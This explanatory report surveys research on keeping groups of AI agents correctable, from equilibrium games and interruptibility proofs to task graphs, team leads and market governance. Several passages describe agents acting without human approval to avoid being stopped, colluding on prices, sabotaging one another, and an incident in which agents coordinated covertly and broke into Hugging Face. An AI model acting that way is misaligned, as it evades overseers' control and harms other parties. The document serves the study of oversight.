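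The formula comes from comparing waiting with acting when μ is positive. The two differ only if the human says no, which prevents a loss if the action is bad and forgoes a gain if it is good. The average benefit of waiting is therefore the average of −u/(1 + e^(u/β)). The factor 1/(1 + e^(u/β)) equals e^(−u/2β) divided by a function that takes the same value at u and −u. Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−u/2β) moves its centre down by σ²/2β. When μ = σ²/2β, the new centre is zero, and the losses prevented and the gains forgone cancel exactly.

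All this assumes that the agent has not ruled out the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error in the model of human preferences can remove the agent's incentive to obey. For example, a robot that wrongly rules out any chance of harm learns nothing from a shutdown order. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most and observe people to find out, yet still resist their attempts to stop it drugging them.

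### Two agents that would each wait alone

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates what can go wrong with two agents. Two countries have AI systems that defend against cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for human approval or switch itself off. System 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

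| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent that waits in this case individually corrigible. If both systems wait, each system gets 6 because the countries can coordinate their response. But if system 2 acts, system 1 gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting. It is therefore an equilibrium for both systems to wait, and also for both to act, as in the stag hunt.

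Each system's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If system 1 is sure that system 2 won't switch off, it does better by waiting unless it thinks system 2 is more than two-thirds likely to act. Two systems can both act without permission because each expects the other to act, even if each would have asked for permission if it were working alone.

### When agents share a payoff

The two countries are rivals, but agents that want the same thing can also fail to wait. In the main analysis by Agrawal and colleagues, two agents and one human all receive the same payoff, but the agents can disagree about how valuable their actions are.

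If the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, an agent that would wait if it were the only agent also waits whatever the other does. The other agent adds the same amount to the payoffs from acting, waiting and switching off, so it doesn't affect the choice. This holds for any number of agents.

When the values of two agents' actions don't just add up, each agent's decision depends on how much its action contributes on top of the other's. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent will wait while the other acts if and only if its belief about this extra contribution passes the single-agent test. Suppose σ and β are both 1 and an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4 alone, so it would wait. If the two actions together produce a bonus of 0.15, the expected contribution rises to 0.55, which is over the limit, and the agent acts.

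In the fuller example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one if the agents ask first. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, so the result is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Again with σ and β at 1, each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. The table shows what agent 1 expects.

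| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap the campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 asks the manager before launching. Otherwise agent 1 launches without asking, because asking would let the manager stop campaign 1 and leave the whole budget with campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 then does best by launching too, so the only equilibrium without random choices is for both to launch without asking.

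These agents were barely willing to ask, since an expected gain of 0.48 is just under the single-agent limit of 0.5. But the problem also arises with more cautious agents. By the same test, it is an equilibrium for both agents to launch whenever each expects its own campaign to gain more than 0.3 and the other's to lose as much, though other equilibria may also exist. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining values, and regard adding them as the exception.

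### How much does one bad equilibrium matter?

Under the paper's definition, a group is corrigible only if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no agent strictly prefers acting or switching off in any other equilibrium (excluding those in which agents choose at random). A single bad equilibrium therefore disqualifies a group, however unlikely the agents are to reach it. The two countries' systems fail this test even though each would get twice as much if both waited as it would if both acted.

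A controller with influence over both countries could make the good outcome much more likely by promising each system 1.1 points for waiting while the other acts, much like the insurance offered to the stag hunters. Waiting would then be the best choice whatever the other system did, and the controller would not have to award any points if both waited. Letting one system see the other's choice before making its own would also work. If system 1 moved first, it would wait, because system 2 would then do best by waiting too. Agrawal and colleagues assume that agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, and they note that relaxing these assumptions could make matters better or worse.

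Changing the agents' expectations isn't enough in the advertising example, because the manager's mistakes mean that it is not an equilibrium for both agents to ask. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agents know every payoff and the human never errs, waiting is weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other agent does. Waiting only gives a perfect human more options. The argument holds even if the agents don't know the payoffs, because a perfect human chooses at least as well as they would, whatever the payoffs are.

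A better manager could therefore prevent the failure, and wouldn't have to be perfect. In the example, the manager has a 27 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a campaign worth 1 point. If that chance fell below about 17 per cent, it would no longer be an equilibrium for both to launch. Better judgement alone wouldn't help the two countries, because a system that waits loses out whenever its rival acts first.

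*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a stricter definition, under which the only equilibrium of any kind must be for both agents to ask for help. In one of its cases, two industrial robots each take one of two resources but don't know which assignment the human prefers. The preferred assignment is worth 4 points and the reverse is worth 1. If both take the same resource, they get 3 or 2, depending on which resource it is. A robot can instead ask the human to choose for it. The human picks the best available option with probability p and the worst otherwise.

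If the robots consider the two assignments equally likely to be right and p exceeds two-thirds, each does best by asking, whatever the other does. The group then meets the strict definition, even though the human may be wrong nearly a third of the time. Designers could aim for such conditions, but they can't assume that better human judgement always helps. Dable-Heath and colleagues found that when agents were unsure whether their best actions depended on each other's choices, in some ranges an agent became less willing to ask as the human became more rational.

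Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied an agent defending a computer network against an attacker. If the human always gives the right advice, the defender has a reason to ask for it whenever it has any doubt about which move is better. It never gains by asking a human who answers at random. They point out that an agent which asks before every action is hardly autonomous, so designers still need to find a way to limit its questions to critical moments.

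### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

The agents in these games have fixed beliefs, but agents that learn from experience can also learn from being interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars learn by trial and error, with rewards for speed and penalties for driving too close to the car in front. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

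Adam's brakes still work, but he can no longer use them safely, even on a snowy bend. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had earlier defined a single agent as safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change how well it learns to act without them. Training each car separately by a method that meets this definition wouldn't solve the problem, because Bob's car is learning from interruptions to Adam's.

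El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a definition of correctability for groups. Agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and what they learn from an action must not depend on how often people interrupt them. The researchers prove that agents can meet this definition if each one sees what all the others did and uses a suitable learning rule. One such rule is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. If Bob's car detects that Adam's car braked, its estimate doesn't depend on whether Adam or the software applied the brakes.

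Learning about every combination of actions soon becomes impractical, since ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations. Many systems therefore use independent learners, which track only their own actions, but such learners fail the test. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a point if they match. Agent B currently prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time, so agent A earns a point 10 per cent of the time when it chooses 0. If people then force B to choose 1 in nine rounds out of ten, this falls to 1 per cent. A doesn't know about the interruptions, so it learns that 0 is worse than it really is.

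The remedy is to tell every agent whenever someone interrupts any of them, and have them all discard that round's data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then meet the definition too. This works only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the round turns out. If people discarded every round that ended in a certain place, for example, the agents would learn that they could never get there.

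To keep exploring, the agents must also ignore some interruptions during training. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, they ignore about one in seven after 1,000 steps and one in fourteen after a million. The schedule is designed for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. Agents could become obedient faster if interruptions were rarer. Interruptions can still affect which equilibrium the agents settle into, because they make some situations more common than others. The proofs cover only agents that store their estimates in a table, not those that use neural networks.

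### Agents that create other agents

Even an agent that accepts shutdown can leave work running that nobody can stop. If a routing program starts a copy of itself to plan the afternoon's deliveries, switching off the original doesn't stop the copy. Soares and colleagues therefore required any new agents to obey shutdown commands too. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, turns this into a formal condition that every agent created by a corrigible agent must shut down on request, leave the off switch alone and create only agents that do the same.

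Nayebi's design gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do its task well. The weights on these objectives ensure that success at the task can't make up for failing to wait for approval. Any new agent that the agent creates inherits the same objectives and weights.

An agent built this way should also wait in the game between the two countries, whatever it expects the other system to do, because the reward for waiting outweighs any advantage from acting first. But it would wait even when the delay did serious harm.

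Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible when it has learned its objectives imperfectly. For a single decision, the limit is proportional to the errors in the agent's learning and planning. The guarantee is much weaker for a series of decisions. As stated in the 2025 paper, the theorem's conditions can hold only if the agent values each round less than a tenth as much as the one before, and the limit then grows more than tenfold with each extra round. A useful guarantee for a long task would therefore require almost perfect learning. An agent that values the future so little also has little reason to plan against being shut down later.

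Inheritance fails if an attacker rewrites an agent, and Nayebi proves that no program can examine an arbitrary agent and its surroundings and always determine whether the agent will ever break the rules. For any computer program, one could build an agent that misbehaves only if that program finishes running. A perfect test would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes, which is known to be impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

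Rules about successors also don't cover agents that influence one another without having created one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents resumed unsanctioned coordination within days of the company clearing their shared channel, although the clearing was a side effect of rebuilding a service and not a deliberate correction, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that training agents to defer to other agents could make large-scale collusion more likely. Training them to resist exploitation by other agents could instead make them more attached to their current goals and so harder for people to correct.

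## Which designs make a large multi-agent system easier to redirect?

A group of agents can accept every correction and still be hard to redirect, because redirecting them also depends on how they divide work and pass on messages. Suppose the delivery firm now runs 100 vans and again tells them to put medicine before parcels. The order has to reach every van without disrupting more plans than necessary, and someone has to resolve conflicts between the new plans.

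The table compares three ways to organise the vans. It assumes that each message has a 95 per cent chance of taking effect.

| Design | Vans that miss the order, on average | Pairs of plans that may clash | Who settles a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vans deal with one another directly | 5 | 4,950 | The two vans |
| Ten teams of ten, each with a leader | 9 | 495 | One or two leaders |
| One planner chooses every route | 5 | 4,950 | The planner |

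Dividing the vans into teams removes nine-tenths of the possible clashes, but the order then has to go through the team leaders. If a leader fails to act on it, the nine other vans in the team miss it too. A single planner can settle every clash, but it has to consider all 4,950 pairs of vans and needs the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central planner could have.

### Weak links between teams

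Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic account of why such divisions help. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if it has strong links within its parts and weak links between them. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it responds to their overall state but hardly to their details. Simon's example is a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. If one cubicle heats up, the warmth soon spreads through its room but takes much longer to reach the next room. The average temperature of the heated room is enough to predict the temperature next door.

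The averaging rule from the leader-follower model shows how large the difference in speed can be. Suppose two depots have five vans each, and every van gives a weight of 1 to each van at its own depot and 0.01 to each van at the other. With time in minutes, a gap between two vans at the same depot shrinks by nearly two-thirds in 12 seconds. A gap between the two depots' averages takes ten minutes to shrink by as much. A controller who redirects one depot therefore has several minutes to watch the result before the change has much effect on the other. But the controller has to send a change meant for both depots to each one separately.

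A single shared resource can undo this separation. In the warehouse example, the switch to a cold store in the back half delayed the wiring of the front half because the shelf fitter and the electrician shared a lift. With a second lift, the electrician could have started on day 9 as promised while the fitter finished the last shelves. The depot would then have opened on time with no other change to the repaired plan. The contractors would have needed both lifts for only one day, so the firm would have had to decide in advance whether that flexibility was worth the rent.

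In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control*, Steinhardt (2023) concludes that modularity could help control systems whose parts adapt to one another, but is almost impossible to achieve in them. The essay is mainly about neural networks but draws its examples from traffic, ecosystems, markets and governments. For example, the United States government divides power between branches, but each branch has found ways to extend its power beyond its original role. Duplicate parts also make control harder, since closing one street may just move its traffic to the next.

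The best reply, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that most of these examples describe a single attempt at control. A controller who tries repeatedly can learn from each failure, as the results on steering by feedback show. The reader also points out that Steinhardt doesn't ask how the American government would have behaved without separate branches. Simon's account requires only weak links between parts, so modules can be useful even when some effects leak between them. Steinhardt's argument is still a reason for designers to keep checking those links, because agents that gain by working around a boundary will probably find a way.

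### A shared record of what depends on what

To find out which plans a change will disrupt, a controller needs to know which tasks depend on which others. A task graph records this by showing each task as a point, with an arrow from one task to another if the second can't start until the first is complete. Four of the nine tasks in the warehouse job depend, directly or indirectly, on the drawing of the back half: the shelves, programming and wiring for that half, and the final test. The graph would have shown the contractors at once that these needed attention, but not that the front wiring would be delayed too, unless someone had also recorded the shared lift.

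*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) introduces LATTE, a system in which language-model agents revise a task graph as they work, starting from a lead agent's draft. In each round, the system finds the tasks that are ready to start and wakes only as many workers as it can use. A worker can claim a ready task, report it complete or propose a new one. Only the lead can take a task away from a stalled worker, order a check or declare a task finished on a worker's behalf. Each worker sees its own task and the tasks immediately before it in the graph, while the lead sees the graph but not the workers' full records.

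Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other designs on three jobs: analysing data, fixing a faulty program and extending a code library. They ran each design on each job with a team of five agents, ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2. The figures for tokens and time cover successful runs.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
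| Peers with no leader | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Leader who assigns all the work | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Task graph fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| Fixed roles in a pipeline | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

LATTE's lead in accuracy over the leaderless peers could be due to chance, but its agents overwrote each other's work far less often, about 4 times per run compared with 35 among the peers and 23 under a leader who assigned everything. The comparison with the fixed graph is the most informative about adapting to change. Letting agents revise the graph raised overall accuracy from 58 to 80 per cent, but didn't affect accuracy in the library job, where the agents knew all the required parts from the start.

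The graph changed during these runs because the agents discovered more work, not because anyone changed the teams' goals, and its rules suit the first kind of change better. Agents can add tasks but can't remove them. If the firm cancelled the parcel shelves, the lead could only mark them as finished, and the system would then treat any work waiting for them as ready to start. Agents can make a new task wait for existing ones but can't make an existing task wait for a new one, so the lead would have to create a second wiring job to follow the cold-store shelves. To support changes of goal, the graph would need a way to withdraw a task and flag everything that depends on it.

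### Does it help to put one agent in charge?

The evidence on central authority is mixed. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all the agents in a group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups were told to form their own teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned work to all the others. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast for people and had baffling controls.

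The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but the groups adopted few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes adopted, largely by keeping to their own files. This in effect divided the agents into modules, but a new goal that involved many of those files would have required many agents to cooperate. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and got most of their changes adopted.

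Paliskara and colleagues found a clearer benefit from central control, since one agent did better than separate agents in all four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
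| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader did better than teams without one at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. When the leader was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than the single agent, but teams with sixteen did not.

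In another setting, four users wanted their code changes accepted before a deadline, but there was too little time to accept every change. Teams of agents achieved about 80 per cent of the possible value, compared with just over 90 per cent for a single agent. Giving the teams a leader and a stated order of priority raised this to 97 per cent. But without a leader, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the order, and so did Sonnet 5 agents when they were also told to drop the last change. Much of the leader's value there seems to have come from the ranking, which a controller could give to the agents directly.

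A simulated clinic gives similar evidence. When each caller had a separate agent, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients in time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 71 per cent of cases. Clearer rules, such as one that allowed agents to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, raised this to 95 per cent, above the 84 per cent achieved by a single agent. Letting agents message one another did not reliably help, and Opus 5 teams did better without messages, perhaps because they could already read shared patient notes.

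Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied what happens when a team's goals conflict. They asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

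In the basic team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 with two less capable models. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team. The table shows each change's estimated gain over the basic team across all five models, and how much of that gain they could attribute to agents testing the whole program, noticing missed cases and trying to fix them.

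| Change | Gain in cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with one agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Write a safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Name a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Do both of the last two | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts, though it didn't lead them to test more. That may be why the combination was the most reliable. Making agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that they were responsible for safety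 didn't close it either, and neither did telling them to refer concerns to the manager.

The combination also worked best in a second programming task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, though it closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6. Testing and fixing explained much less of the difference between teams and single agents in this task. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1 teams above that of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, so the results may not hold for other developers' models.

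These studies disagree less than they first appear to. The basic sepsis team already had a boss who could hand out work, but it lacked an agent that was responsible for the whole result and free to correct it. The researchers who shared a budget lacked a ranking. The game builders had a chief who could assign work, but Anthropic says the models had poor taste in games, and a chief running the same model could hardly make up for that. The studies also measured different things, since the budget experiment scored completed work precisely and the game test ended in a general judgement of quality.

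This suggests that a controller who announces a new goal should state which tasks come first and name an agent to check the combined result. That is an inference, because no outside controller replaced the agents' goal partway through any of these experiments.

### Making sure a change takes effect

A controller can limit the damage from a bad change with a staged rollout, trying the change on a few agents first. This fits Steinhardt's advice to grow large safe systems out of small ones. But a small trial can hide collective effects. Suppose the city in Braess's example had tested its free link by giving permits to 500 of the 4,000 drivers. Those drivers would have saved 20 minutes each, and the trial would have looked like a success, even though opening the link to everyone would have slowed all the drivers down. The only warning would have been slightly longer journeys for the drivers without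 permits.

The controller should therefore also measure what happens to agents outside the trial, and try the change on whole modules where it can. If a town's traffic hardly mixes with its neighbours', a trial that includes every driver in the town will reveal the jam. Changing whole teams at a time also means that fewer agents have to work with others that still follow the old goal. When agents are nearly identical, staging the change also stops them all reacting at once. In a related result, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents used more of the available capacity when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one.

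During a rollout, agents need to know which instructions other agents are following. The controller could number each version of the instructions and have agents mark their work with the version they used. A tester who received a drawing marked "version 1" after the switch to a cold store would then know to query it. The controller could also see how many agents had switched. But an agent may acknowledge an update without acting on it, as the water-network example showed, so a copied version number is weak evidence that the agent has switched. Its first action towards the new goal is better evidence.

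Storing the latest plan where everyone can read it isn't enough either. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that agents may go on treating a document in a shared folder as current after the work has moved on. They recommend ways for people and agents to question and update a document's status. They base this advice on studies of two teams and their own experience, and have not yet tested it. They also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving agents files of background information raised costs without generally improving success.

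Better evidence supports checks immediately before a commitment. Paliskara and colleagues simulated group food orders and bookings in which one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But that agent had the message in view when it did so in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs, depending on the model. The researchers reran failed runs under different rules, and the table shows how often the second attempt honoured the request.

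| Rule for the second attempt | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 46% | 30% |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47% | 29% |
| Nobody may place it with messages unread | 73% | 62% |

The leader's authority made no difference here because the leader could miss the message as easily as any other agent. The block on unread messages addressed this problem, and it applied at the last point when a mistake was still easy to correct. It can't help if the message never arrives, and an agent can still read a request and ignore it.

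A stricter rule is that no agent may both start and approve an important action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the practices that organisations already use with people and can extend to AI agents. Having people approve the actions, however, can require many staff. If 1,000 agents each take ten irreversible actions a day, and a person needs one minute to check each action, the firm would need about 21 people checking actions for eight hours a day. It could reduce this number by designing the work so that fewer actions are irreversible.

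### Smaller groups or better institutions?

Davenport (2026) concludes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport thinks that people can properly oversee a small group, perhaps fewer than ten agents, but that no group of people could keep track of a much larger one. The main example is the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately, but the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

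The main weakness of this proposal is that a small group can do serious harm and a large one can be useful. Anthropic gave just three agents incompatible orders, and they sabotaged one another. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A limit on group size would also be easy to evade, because a company could run 1,000 groups of nine whose actions affect one another through the same websites or markets. Davenport is right that human attention is scarce, but the figure of ten is a guess. Limiting what agents may do without approval would address the danger more directly than limiting their number.

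The right controls also depend on who owns the agents. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation governs every agent, it can change all their instructions itself, as the delivery firm can with its own vans. If several organisations share a platform, each can change only its own agents and must rely on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, nobody has authority over the whole system. Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each situation but don't prescribe any or recommend policies. They also note that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents in mid-2026, so there was little practical experience to draw on.

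In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose governing agents that belong to different owners by having them trade inside a controlled market. They think AI with general human-level abilities may first appear as a network of specialised agents that hire one another. Each agent in the market would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to deposit money that it would lose if it behaved dangerously. Agents would also pay fees for harming others, for example by filling a shared database with repetitive text.

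In a market like this, a controller could change the agents' behaviour in several ways without knowing their plans. It could raise a fee and let each agent work out how to respond, or use circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues want circuit breakers to start with local measures, such as slowing down particular agents, and to pause the whole system only if necessary. This is wise, because a rule that stopped every agent at the same threshold could repeat the mistake made with Germany's solar panels. They also want any stop order to cover work that an agent has delegated to others, which is necessary for a group to stay correctable.

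Tomašev and colleagues admit that the market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. They also acknowledge that agents may overwhelm the people who check their actions, and that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive. Agents with stricter checks could therefore lose business to those with looser ones unless customers will pay extra for certified safety.

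The strongest objection to using a market is that agents can collude. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Tomašev and colleagues foresee such collusion and propose searching trading records for signs of it, but say the methods still need work. If a controller raised a fee in this market, the agents might pass it on together instead of changing their behaviour.

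The plan also requires someone with the authority to design the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that, on the current course, an agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A new goal could then spread quickly through one platform while agents on the others kept acting on the old goal.
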